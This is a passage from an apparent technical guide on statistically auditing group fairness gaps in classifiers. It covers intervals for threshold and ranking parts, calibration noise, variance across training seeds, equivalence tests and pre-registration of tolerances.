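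In their radiograph study, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant gap between racial groups in the FPR for "no finding" but not in AUROC, and the plotted ROC curves of Black and white patients looked similar. But each racial group had only about 35 positives for this label. With an AUROC near 0.8, a group would have to differ from the rest by about 0.13 to be significant at the 1% level they used, even before correcting for multiple tests. For the FPR, a difference of about 7 percentage points would be significant. Their results are good evidence of different operating points, but the study could have missed a substantial difference in ranking. The same caution applies to the race gaps within hospitals in the larger study by Lotfinia and colleagues.

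Some methods even treat a non-significant result as proof of fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates confidence intervals without resampling, which is faster than the bootstrap and gave more accurate coverage in its simulations. But it issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval contains zero. A developer could get this certificate by testing on fewer people, which widens the interval, whereas a small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

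### Intervals for the threshold and ranking parts

An analyst can estimate how much of a gap comes from the threshold by putting an interval on the threshold part, the learned-feature part, and the difference between them. Comparing two significance tests doesn't provide this estimate.

1. Choose the two groups and the order of the split before looking at the results.
2. Resample people with all their records, as in the test above.
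3. In each new sample, redraw both ROC curves, find both operating points at the shared threshold, and calculate the ranking part and the threshold part.
4. In the same sample, subtract the ranking part from the threshold part.
5. After at least 1,000 samples, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each quantity as its 95% interval.

The analyst doesn't recentre the values here, because the aim is to estimate the real gap. If the threshold came from separate validation data, it stays fixed. If it came from the test cases, the analyst has to choose it again in each new sample.

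In the earlier worked example, the TPR gap was 34 points. Suppose each group has 200 positives and 800 negatives, with one record per person. With group A's FPR as the reference, the approximate intervals are:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 34 points | 26 to 43 |
| Ranking part | 15 points | 5 to 25 |
| Threshold part | 19 points | 12 to 27 |
| Threshold part minus ranking part | 4 points | −11 to 19 |

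The data are enough to conclude that both parts are above zero, but not to tell which is larger. Even with about 13 times as many people, the interval for the difference between them would exclude zero only about half the time.

The difference has to be calculated from the same samples because the two parts are not independent. If a new sample places group B's matched operating point too high, the threshold part becomes too large and the ranking part too small by the same amount. Treating the parts as independent would give an interval of −8 to 16 points, which is too narrow.

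The analyst also has to compare the same two groups in every sample. If the analyst instead picks the highest and lowest group each time, the interval can almost never include zero. In Lotfinia and colleagues' model for detecting a collapsed lung, the largest AUROC difference between racial groups was 0.041, with an interval of 0.017 to 0.112. That interval excludes zero, which seems to show a real difference, but the recentred test gave a corrected p-value of 0.54.

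*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to measures at a single threshold. It models each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives, draws plausible values for all four counts together, and calculates every measure from the same draw. This gives joint intervals for TPR and FPR gaps. The split also requires the ROC curves, which can't be calculated from these four counts.

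### Noise in calibration gaps

Many audits compare the average absolute calibration error of each group, meaning the average distance between the scores and the actual frequency of positives. Taking absolute values inflates small errors, just as it inflates small gaps between groups. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, give the expected result for a true error e with a standard error σ, if the estimate is normally distributed:

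expected absolute error = σ√(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A perfectly calibrated score therefore has an expected absolute error of about 0.8σ, and this error is larger in smaller groups.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the size of this effect with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 8,830 patients and measured its average absolute calibration error on random samples of other patients. The error was 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500, 4.8 in samples of 8,000 and 4.4 in samples of 32,000. A group of 500 patients and a group of 8,000 would thus seem to differ by about 8 per thousand even if the model were equally well calibrated for both.

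Their most effective correction shrinks all the estimated errors by one common factor, chosen so that the smaller errors plus sampling noise would produce the observed average. With 500 patients, it lowered the estimate from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, which is still too high. It can also overcorrect when a model is clearly miscalibrated.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on squared errors, which makes the noise easier to remove. The expected squared error is e² + σ², so an analyst can subtract the estimated σ², much as Lum and colleagues do for the variance between groups.

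Many calibration measures divide the scores into bins, as a reliability curve does, and the choice of bins also affects the result. *KAISEN* compared equal-width bins with equal-size bins in 1,248 group results, and the calibration error differed by 0.010 on average and by up to 0.069.

The way a program bins tied scores can create much larger errors. Biswas (2026) audited a model that estimates the probability that a video frame shows a manipulated face, in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*. An earlier version of the work had reported significant calibration gaps by gender, age and skin appearance, which Biswas traced to the handling of ties.

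The program sorted the frames by score and cut the list into bins of equal size. Frames with the same score stayed in their original order, which listed real and fake frames separately. Some bins therefore contained only real frames and others only fake ones. In one dataset, every frame scored 0.838 and 83.0% of the frames were fake. The correct calibration error was 0.008, but the program reported 0.268. Tied scores are common after recalibration with isotonic regression.

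Biswas corrected the program by ordering tied frames at random. The measured error in each subgroup fell by a factor of two to four, and none of the gaps remained significant. But the intervals are wide, because the test frames showed only 70 people and Biswas resampled people, not frames. The worst age group's calibration error was 0.045 higher than the error across all frames, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.062. The reported gaps were unfounded, but a test with so few people can't show that the score is equally well calibrated for every group.

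## How much of a gap changes when the model is retrained

The intervals in the previous section show how much a gap could change if the same model were tested on different cases. The gap can also change when the model is retrained. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training cases, so a second run with the same data and settings produces a different model. The variation between such runs is called training variance. Developers can measure it by training the model several times with different seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices.

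Resampling one model's test cases can't show how much the gap varies between training runs, because each person keeps the score that model gave them. Suppose a model has a TPR gap of 10 points, with an interval of 8 to 12 because the test set is large. Four more training runs could produce gaps of 3, 15, 7 and 12 points, each with an equally narrow interval.

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A hospital that will use one finished model unchanged needs to know only that model's gap, and sampling variance covers the uncertainty. But a claim that an architecture learns worse features for women, or that a new method halves the gap, is about every model the same procedure might produce. The same applies to expectations about next year's retrained version.

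### Identical runs with different gaps

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, measured how much gaps vary between training runs that should, in theory, produce identical models. They reproduced 27 published techniques for training image classifiers, 22 of them designed to reduce bias, and ran each one 16 times with the same seed, data, data order and initial weights. For one bias-reduction technique, the gender gap in the share of positive decisions ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, a difference of 12.6 percentage points.

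That figure is the largest among 189 combinations of technique and measure, so it isn't typical. The standard deviation across the same 16 runs was 2.9 points. For an ordinary network that recognises objects in photographs, the same measure, averaged over all objects, varied by less than 0.1 points.

The differences come from the software. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) explains that PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, selects the fastest way to do the calculations during a run. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Training can amplify this small difference until the models disagree on many cases.

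Qian and colleagues show that a single training run can mislead. One model had a disparity of 17.9%, below the 20% limit that an American legal case had used for the same measure. An identical run reached 20.4% and would have failed. In another experiment, a bias-reduction method seemed to work because one run of it scored 6.1% on a bias measure and one run of the baseline scored 7.8%. Averaged over 16 runs, the method did worse than the baseline, scoring 8.7% against 7.4%. Only 11 of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that Qian and colleagues surveyed used several identical runs.

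### The order of the training cases

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) investigated which random choices matter most. They trained a small network to predict income from American census data, with 50 runs per setting. They tracked how the average of the TPR and FPR gaps between women and men changed over many epochs (complete passes through the training data).

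When the runs had the same data order but different initial weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The same pattern appeared in predicting employment and recognising smiles in photographs.

A network updates its weights after each small batch of cases, and Ganesh and colleagues found that the most recent batches strongly affected the gap. Models with different training histories ended up with similar gaps after training on the same final sequence of batches. In one experiment, they took trained models and ran one more epoch, with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches. This reduced the gap about as well as established bias-reduction methods.

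High-earning women were the smallest subgroup in the training data, and the share of them whose prediction changed between epochs was almost twice that of any other subgroup. Ganesh and colleagues measured only yes-or-no decisions, so they can't tell whether the ranking within each group also changed. Ending training with many high-earning women may simply raise all women's scores, which would change only the part of the gap that comes from the threshold.

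One suggested way to save compute is to train the model once and measure the gap after each epoch, instead of training it repeatedly. The gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. This works only after accuracy has levelled off, and it misses variation from the choice of training cases. It is a useful first check on whether a gap is unstable, but it can't replace separate runs when there is enough compute for them.

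### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

Even if the group gap barely changes between runs, the decisions about individuals can change a great deal. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and trained a model on each. For every test case, they calculated the probability that two of these models agree:

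self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

Here B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that classify the case as negative, and B₁ is the number that classify it as positive. If all 101 models give the same classification, the result is 1. If 91 classify the case as positive and 10 as negative, it is 0.82. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the decision depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

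For random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on the COMPAS data, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the test cases and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. Even so, the average differences in error rates between racial groups were small. Arbitrary decisions were about equally common in both racial groups, but in a census dataset on income they were more common for men than for women.

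Cooper and colleagues conclude that most common fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers look at many models instead of one. This is a good reason to distrust a large gap from a single run on a small dataset. But people receive decisions from one model, which may have a large gap even if the average over 101 models is near zero. Some average gaps also remained. In the census data, the share of high earners that the models missed differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points between women and men.

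They also tested a remedy that takes the majority vote of the 101 models and makes no decision when self-consistency is below 0.75. For random forests on COMPAS, this would leave almost half the cases undecided.

### How much of the seed spread is real

Test results can exaggerate the differences between models trained with different seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their success was mostly luck with particular images.

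The reason is that fully trained runs differ mainly in which borderline cases they get wrong, and they make these errors almost independently. Suppose a group has 100 positives. Every run treats 60 of them the same way, and each of the other 40 has an even chance of detection in any run. The group's TPR then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs, although all the runs would have the same TPR in a large population. Jordan removes this noise with the following formula:

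true variance between runs = n / (n − 1) × (observed variance − sum of case variances / n²)

Here n is the number of test cases. If a share p of the runs gets a case wrong, that case's variance is p(1 − p). For a group's TPR, n is the number of positives in that group. In the example, the observed variance and the subtracted term are both 0.001, so the true variance is zero. For CIFAR-10, the corrected standard deviation was 0.033 points.

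Jordan found two exceptions in which runs really differed, unstable training and testing on data unlike the training data. In the first, a large language model that Jordan adapted to a new task 1,000 times had a corrected standard deviation of 2.08 points. In the second, the corrected standard deviation was several times larger than usual. Jordan studied overall accuracy, not group gaps, but a group that is rare in the training data may resemble the second exception. That would fit the instability that Ganesh and colleagues found for high-earning women.

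### A speech model trained with six seeds

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy compared training variance with the effect of a deliberate design choice, how much a speech-to-text model compresses its audio. In their model, Granite-Speech-2B, a component called the projector compresses the audio into units called tokens before a language model writes the transcript. They trained the model at five compression settings, which produce between 63 and 168 tokens for every 10 seconds of audio.

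Every run started from the same published weights and adjusted the projector and a small part of the language model, using 460 hours of clear read speech. The seed could therefore affect only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network dropout randomly switched off during training.

The word error rate is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken. The study's main measure, the normalised gap, is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates divided by the overall rate. A second measure is the ratio of the highest group rate to the lowest.

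Ginjala and colleagues crossed three compression settings with three seeds to compare the two influences fairly. The table shows how much of the variation among these nine runs each influence explains. The p-values are from tests of whether the seed had an effect.

| Groups | Measure | Compression | Seed | p-value for the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalised gap | 8.3% | 85.3% | 0.009 |
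| Ethnicity | Ratio | 40.6% | 53.2% | 0.073 |
| Accent | Normalised gap | 1.1% | 91.0% | 0.064 |
| First language | Ratio | 15.4% | 59.1% | 0.142 |
| Socioeconomic status | Ratio | 28.0% | 46.3% | 0.095 |
| Gender | Normalised gap | 87.5% | 9.4% | 0.048 |
| Age | Normalised gap | 90.8% | 4.9% | 0.272 |

The researchers chose the first row as their main result before seeing any data. For ethnicity, changing the seed altered the normalised gap far more than changing the compression did. This difference is smaller when the ethnicity gap is expressed as a ratio. For gender and age, compression changed the gap more than the seed did. With only nine runs, the rows other than the first are suggestive at best.

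They also trained six models at the standard compression setting, each with a different random seed. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate at every setting, the six rates spanned 4.68 points, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Enlarging the accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the standard deviation across seeds (1.27 before, 1.22 after).

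Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The six error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on new recordings of the same kind as the training data, but they spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed that did best on the first set did worst on Common Voice. This pattern matches Jordan's second exception.

A ratio or normalised gap can also change because the model gets worse for everyone. The accent ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for that rate left only 4% of the ratio's variance across seeds. The same adjustment left 81% of the variance in the main ethnicity gap.

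The seed's effect was weaker when the researchers trained on 960 hours of more varied speech. For 30 combinations of groups and measures, they compared the standard deviation across seeds with the standard deviation across compression settings. The deviation across seeds was larger in 23 combinations with 460 hours of data, but in only 6 with 960 hours. For the main ethnicity gap, the ratio of seed deviation to compression deviation fell from 2.82 to 1.08. But more data doesn't always reduce the variation across seeds, which had grown between 100 and 460 hours.

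Ginjala and colleagues turned these results into a seed budget. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds, two single runs must differ by more than 2.77σ before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. For the main ethnicity gap, σ was 0.108, so the limit is 0.30. To detect a true difference d between two methods 80% of the time, each method needs about this many seeds:

seeds per method = 15.7 × σ² / d²

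The ethnicity ratio had a standard deviation of 0.278 across seeds, so detecting a difference of 0.5 requires five seeds. The accent ratio requires 94, which the researchers call "more than anyone will train". With 960 hours of data, the ethnicity ratio requires only one seed.

They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated σ from six runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true σ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of seeds needed depends on σ², so it could be anywhere from 2 to about 30, instead of five. The study also covers only one family of models, and because transcription has no decision threshold, the study can't show which part of a classifier's gap would vary.

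### A protocol for repeated training

1. **Vary every random source, but keep the test set fixed.** Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend randomising as many sources as possible, including the data sample, the initial weights, random changes to images and the search for good training settings. If all runs share one arbitrary choice, averaging them can't remove its effect. For measuring training variance, the analyst should resample only the training cases. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), the seed also changes which cases are in the test set, so the reported spread combines training variance with sampling variance.

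2. **Reselect the threshold in each run by the same rule.** As when comparing two versions of a model, a threshold copied from the first run could change the gap simply because another run scores everyone slightly higher. The rule could be to detect 85% of the positives in the validation set. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) is an example of retuning the thresholds for every model, with five seeds.

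3. **Split the gap in each run.** Use the same reference group each time and keep the signs. Averaging the runs' scores first would create a new combined model, whose gap may differ from that of any model in use.

4. **Pair the seeds when comparing two methods.** Train both methods with seed 1, both with seed 2, and so on, then analyse the differences within pairs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs:

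 variance = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the methods' standard deviations across seeds, and ρ is the correlation between their results for the same seed. If both standard deviations are 4 points and there are five pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points when ρ is 0 and 1.1 points when ρ is 0.8. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in an economic simulation, but correlations may be much lower for neural networks, since even identical runs can give different results, so the analyst should report ρ.

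5. **Report all runs.** Give each group's TPR and FPR and both parts of the gap for every seed, including seeds with poor results. A count of passes loses information. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, found that about ten paired seeds could detect a 10-point difference in the success rates of two game-playing programs. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each program had learned the task would have needed about a hundred.

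*Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares a bias-reduction method with a baseline and holds the random seeds constant to isolate the method's effect. With only one pair of runs, this design can't show whether the improvement would recur with another seed.

Qian and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model several times and keep the fairest version. But Jordan's results show that a run that looks best on one set of cases may be no better than average on another. Developers who select a model this way should choose it on validation data and report its gap on a separate test set.

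### A worked example with five seeds

Suppose an analyst trains a classifier with five seeds, reselects the threshold each time and splits the TPR gap.

| Seed | TPR gap | Threshold part | Ranking part | Threshold part as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 114% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 106% |
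| 5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Mean | 0.148 | 0.130 | 0.018 | |
| 95% interval | 0.121 to 0.175 | 0.074 to 0.186 | −0.021 to 0.057 | |

The interval is the mean plus or minus 2.776 × SD / √5, where SD is the standard deviation across the five runs. The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For the threshold part, the standard deviation is 0.045, so the interval extends 0.056 on each side of the mean.

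The threshold part is positive in every run and its interval excludes zero, so retraining is unlikely to make it disappear. The ranking part changes sign between runs, and its interval includes both zero and 5 points, which could matter to patients. The analyst can therefore say that the threshold contributes to the gap, but would need an equivalence test, and usually more runs, to say that the ranking contributes nothing.

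The analyst can also subtract one part from the other within each run. The mean difference is 0.112, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.204, so these runs support the claim that the threshold part is larger.

The shares in the last column are harder to interpret. Two exceed 100% because the ranking part is negative in those runs. Shares become much more erratic when the total gap is small. With a threshold part of 0.05 and a ranking part of −0.04, the gap is 0.01 and the threshold's share is 500%. If the ranking part falls by 2 percentage points, to −0.06, the gap becomes −0.01 and the share becomes −500%. Analysts should therefore report both parts in percentage points. If readers need a share, dividing the mean threshold part by the mean gap gives a steadier figure, here 88%, but even this is unreliable if the interval for the mean gap comes close to zero.

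### Adding the uncertainty from the test sample

All five models met the same test cases, so the intervals in the table leave out sampling variance. Reveron-Fonseca separates the two sources with a formula that also applies to a classifier's error rate:

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / S + (variance between people) / N + (interaction) / (S × N)

S is the number of runs and N is the number of people in the test set. The second term arises because some people are hard to classify in every run. The third term, the interaction, arises because a run may misclassify people whom other runs classify correctly. More runs reduce the first and third terms, but only a larger test set can reduce the second.

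The analyst can resample patients, keeping each patient's records together, apply each new sample to all five models at once, and recalculate the average threshold part. Suppose this gives a standard error of 0.030. The standard error across seeds is 0.045 / √5 = 0.020. Combining them gives √(0.030² + 0.020²) = 0.036, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.20. This is slightly too wide, because both standard errors include the interaction between seeds and patients. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard error would stay close to 0.030, so this analyst would gain more from additional test patients than from a sixth run.

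### When more seeds add nothing

Some classifiers have no training variance of this kind. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, for example, has a single best set of weights for a given training set, and every seed leads to it, apart from tiny numerical differences. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 points. McConvey and colleagues repeated one of their interventions on student records with 20 seeds, using logistic regression, and each group's TPR and FPR barely changed. An interval based on 20 such runs would be far too narrow, because they all repeat the same result.

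The radiograph models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested are also logistic regressions on fixed features. The randomness comes from training the encoder, the network that produces those features, so changing the regression's seed would not have measured training variance. For the encoders they trained themselves, they therefore repeated three of the training methods with two additional seeds each. An analyst who downloads an encoder usually has only one version and can't measure how much the gap depends on its training.

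The analyst can still test how much the gap depends on who was in the training data by drawing new sets of training patients with replacement, much as Cooper and colleagues did with training cases, and refitting the prediction layer on each set. Refitting a logistic regression takes little compute, so a hundred repetitions are realistic even where retraining the whole network once is not.

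## Setting the acceptable gap before seeing the results

The tolerance is the largest gap an analyst will accept. The analyst has to choose it, because intervals show only how large the gap could plausibly be. An analyst who declares a tolerance of 5 percentage points in TPR agrees to accept a gap of 3 points, even if it is clearly not zero, and to reject a gap of 7. The analyst also agrees not to change the tolerance after seeing the results.

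In the five-seed example in the previous section, the ranking part averaged 1.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to 4.8. With a tolerance of 5 points, the analyst can conclude that the ranking part is acceptably small on that test set, but with a tolerance of 4 points, the same data are inconclusive. An analyst who has already seen the interval can find reasons to prefer 5, so the tolerance has to be set before the results are known.

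### Three verdicts

The analyst compares the whole interval, not just the estimate, with the tolerance. If the interval lies entirely inside the acceptable range, the gap is within the tolerance. If it lies entirely outside, the gap exceeds the tolerance. If it crosses the limit, the data leave the question undecided. Here are some examples with a tolerance of 0.05, which makes gaps between −0.05 and 0.05 acceptable:

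| 90% interval for the gap | Does it exclude zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Yes | Within the tolerance |
| −0.02 to 0.03 | No | Within the tolerance |
| −0.02 to 0.08 | No | Undecided |
| 0.02 to 0.09 | Yes | Undecided |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | Yes | Exceeds the tolerance |

A significant gap can be acceptable, and a non-significant gap can be too uncertain to accept.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build an audit around these three verdicts. They stress that an auditor should not treat "insufficient information" as a pass, but should collect more data or follow a procedure fixed in advance. They tried the audit on the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver. Every insurer failed, with quotes $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were not white, after adjustment for risk and location. The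 insurance industry has disputed the measure of risk in these data, and Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration, not as a finding about any one insurer.

### Equivalence tests and the burden of proof

Every statistical test starts from an assumption that stands until the data contradict it, so whoever wants to reject it has to supply the evidence.

| Test | Starting assumption | Who needs strong data |
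|---|---|---|
| Significance test | The gap is zero | Anyone who alleges a gap |
| Violation test | The gap is within the tolerance | Anyone who alleges an unacceptable gap |
| Equivalence test | The gap is at or beyond the tolerance | The developer who wants the model to pass |

A developer can pass the first two tests more easily by collecting little data, so Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence tests for audits. The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original.

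An equivalence test combines two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap of 0.05 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gap of −0.05 or less. The model passes only if the data rule out both. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval leaves out 5% on each side, but the true gap can be beyond only one limit, so the chance of a false pass is about 5%.

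Many audits require every pair of groups to pass. These audits need no correction for multiple tests, since extra requirements can't make a false pass more likely. But a good model is more likely to fail when there are more comparisons. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent comparisons has only a 26% chance of passing all of them.

### Certifying a violation or screening for one

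A regulator who wants to fine a company has to avoid false accusations, while a hospital looking for early signs of trouble may prefer some false alarms to a missed problem. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes violation certification for the first purpose and a separate test, sensitivity screening, for the second.

For certification, the auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for the gap and declares a violation only if the bound is above the tolerance. If the true gap equals the tolerance, the auditor falsely declares a violation about 5% of the time in large samples. This rate falls towards zero for smaller gaps. A bound between zero and the tolerance is evidence of a gap but not of a violation.

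The screening tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance. At the simulation settings, the more sensitive of the two raises an alert 12.6% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance. When the gap exceeds the tolerance by two standard errors, the formulas give a detection rate of 74%, compared with 64% for certification.

However, simply running the certification test with an error rate of 12.6% instead of 5% should work better. It would detect the same violation 80% of the time, and false alarms would become rare for gaps well inside the tolerance. The screening test raises an alert in about 5% of audits however small the gap is, because part of it compares two random halves of the same group, which differ only by chance. The distinction between screening and certification is more useful than this screening test.

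Both methods compare a group with a reference value, such as the overall rate, and assume that the auditor knows this value almost exactly. When two groups of similar size are compared, both rates are uncertain, so the auditor needs an interval for their difference. The auditor also needs an equivalence test to conclude that the gap is acceptable, because failing to certify a violation doesn't show this.

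### A worked example with seeds and patients

Suppose the tolerance for the TPR gap is 0.05, and the gap averages 0.03 over several training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. The 90% interval uses the same formula as the five-seed example in the previous section, with a multiplier of 1.833 for ten seeds and 2.920 for three.

This interval estimates how models from this training procedure would perform on average on this test set. An interval for future patients must also include sampling variance. With 400 positives per group and a TPR near 0.8, the standard error of the gap from sampling alone is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.028.

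| Claim about | Data | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| This test set | 10 seeds | 0.018 to 0.042 | Within the tolerance |
| This test set | 3 seeds | −0.004 to 0.064 | Undecided |
| The patient population | 400 positives per group | −0.017 to 0.077 | Undecided |
| The patient population | 2,200 positives per group | 0.010 to 0.050 | Just within the tolerance |

Running more seeds can't establish the third claim. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.02, so more seeds could remove at most half of the sampling variance, and the interval would still cover at least −0.003 to 0.063.

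The figure of 2,200 comes from solving for the number of positives that brings the upper end of the interval down to 0.05:

positives per group = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.645 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,200

Here 0.02 is the distance between the estimate and the tolerance. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test 44,000 people in each group. To cover the uncertainty from ten seeds as well, it needs about 3,000 positives per group.

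If the true gap is 0.03, a study of this size will still fail about half of the time, because the interval will cross the limit whenever the estimate is above 0.03. For an 80% chance of passing, the analyst has to replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 4,950 positives per group. The requirement would be about 1,100 if there were no true gap and about 20,000 if the true gap were 0.04.

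### How many training runs a claim of equality takes

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculate how many training runs are needed to claim that two methods perform equally well. Researchers often make this claim after training each method a few times and finding no significant difference.

Their main example compares two ways of training a network to recognise images unlike its training data. With two runs per method, the average AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.708. The difference was smaller than the equality margin of 0.01, which plays the same role as a tolerance, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Even if the methods were exactly equal, two runs of each would have only about a 3% chance of showing equality within that margin.

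For an 80% chance of success when the methods are equal, the formula is:

runs per method = 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 0.008 and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs per method, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the corrected number to 45. If the methods really differ by the 0.0056 observed in the experiment, showing that they are within 0.01 of each other takes about 42 runs per method.

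The estimate of 12 is rough because s comes from only four runs in total. Plausible values of s give anything from 4 runs to thousands. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method, then a fresh experiment of the size the formula gives. They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 networks that differ only in their seed. Sizing the experiment from the pilot's estimate of s gave a success rate of 66% instead of the intended 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of s raised the rate to 80%, but the typical experiment grew from 9 runs per method to 14.

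An analyst testing one method's group gap needs fewer runs, because only one average is uncertain. In the worked example above, eight seeds would give about an 80% chance of passing on the fixed test set, and three seeds about 30%. These seed counts don't apply to other models or data.

### What to register for a claim about causes

The tolerance is only one of the choices that can determine the result. An analyst who wants to claim that a gap comes from the threshold rather than the ranking should write down at least the following before seeing any test results.

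| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men, as recorded at admission |
| Measure | TPR for a collapsed lung |
| Threshold rule | Detect 85% of all positives in the validation set, reselected in every run |
| Order of the split | Move women to men's FPR, and report the other order as a secondary result |
| Seeds | Ten, numbered 1 to 10, all reported |
| Exclusions | Only images without a recorded sex |
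| Tolerances | 5 points for the whole gap, 3 for the threshold part and 3 for the ranking part |
| If undecided | Collect another 1,000 positives per group, then test once more with an error rate that allows for two tests |

Naming the two groups also avoids the upward bias of the largest gap among many groups.

Each part needs its own tolerance because the analyst has to show both that the threshold part exceeds its tolerance and that the ranking part is within its own. In the five-seed example, the 90% interval for the threshold part is 8.7 to 17.3 points, well above the tolerance of 3. The interval for the ranking part, −1.2 to 4.8, crosses its tolerance of 3. With the tolerances in the table, the data therefore support the claim about the threshold part but leave the claim about the ranking part undecided.

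The whole gap still needs its own tolerance, because two parts of 2.9 points each would both pass but add up to a gap of 5.8 points. Conversely, two large parts with opposite signs can produce a small gap.

### Two protocols to build on

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) divides registration into two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, outcome, features, data, exclusions, success measures and comparison models. After training but before opening the test data, they record the final model, its settings and seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and every change from the first plan. For a claim about a group gap, the groups, the tolerances and the order of the split belong in the first phase. The exact threshold depends on the trained model, so it belongs in the second.

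Six PhD students used the protocol in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. During training, one came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that registration makes results more accurate.

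Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, provide a more detailed model. Their protocol will compare how language models treat people from different regions and communities in Iraq. It has several rules that would also suit a classifier audit:

- For each confirmatory test, the plan gives the smallest effect that the test could detect. This calculation led them to raise the number of paired requests in the refusal test from 30 to 50.
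- Any subset with fewer than 25 pairs gets the label "insufficient sample" and no test.
- A finding counts only if it is significant in two complete, independent runs.
- A public log records every departure from the plan, with its date, reason and effect.

They also decline to register a hypothesis about the quality of answers, because they haven't yet written the scoring rules. In their review of draft questions, the first reviewer found at least one fault in 24 of 25 question groups, which shows the value of checking the materials before fixing a plan. The protocol has not yet produced results for any model.

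### Selective reporting and the multiverse

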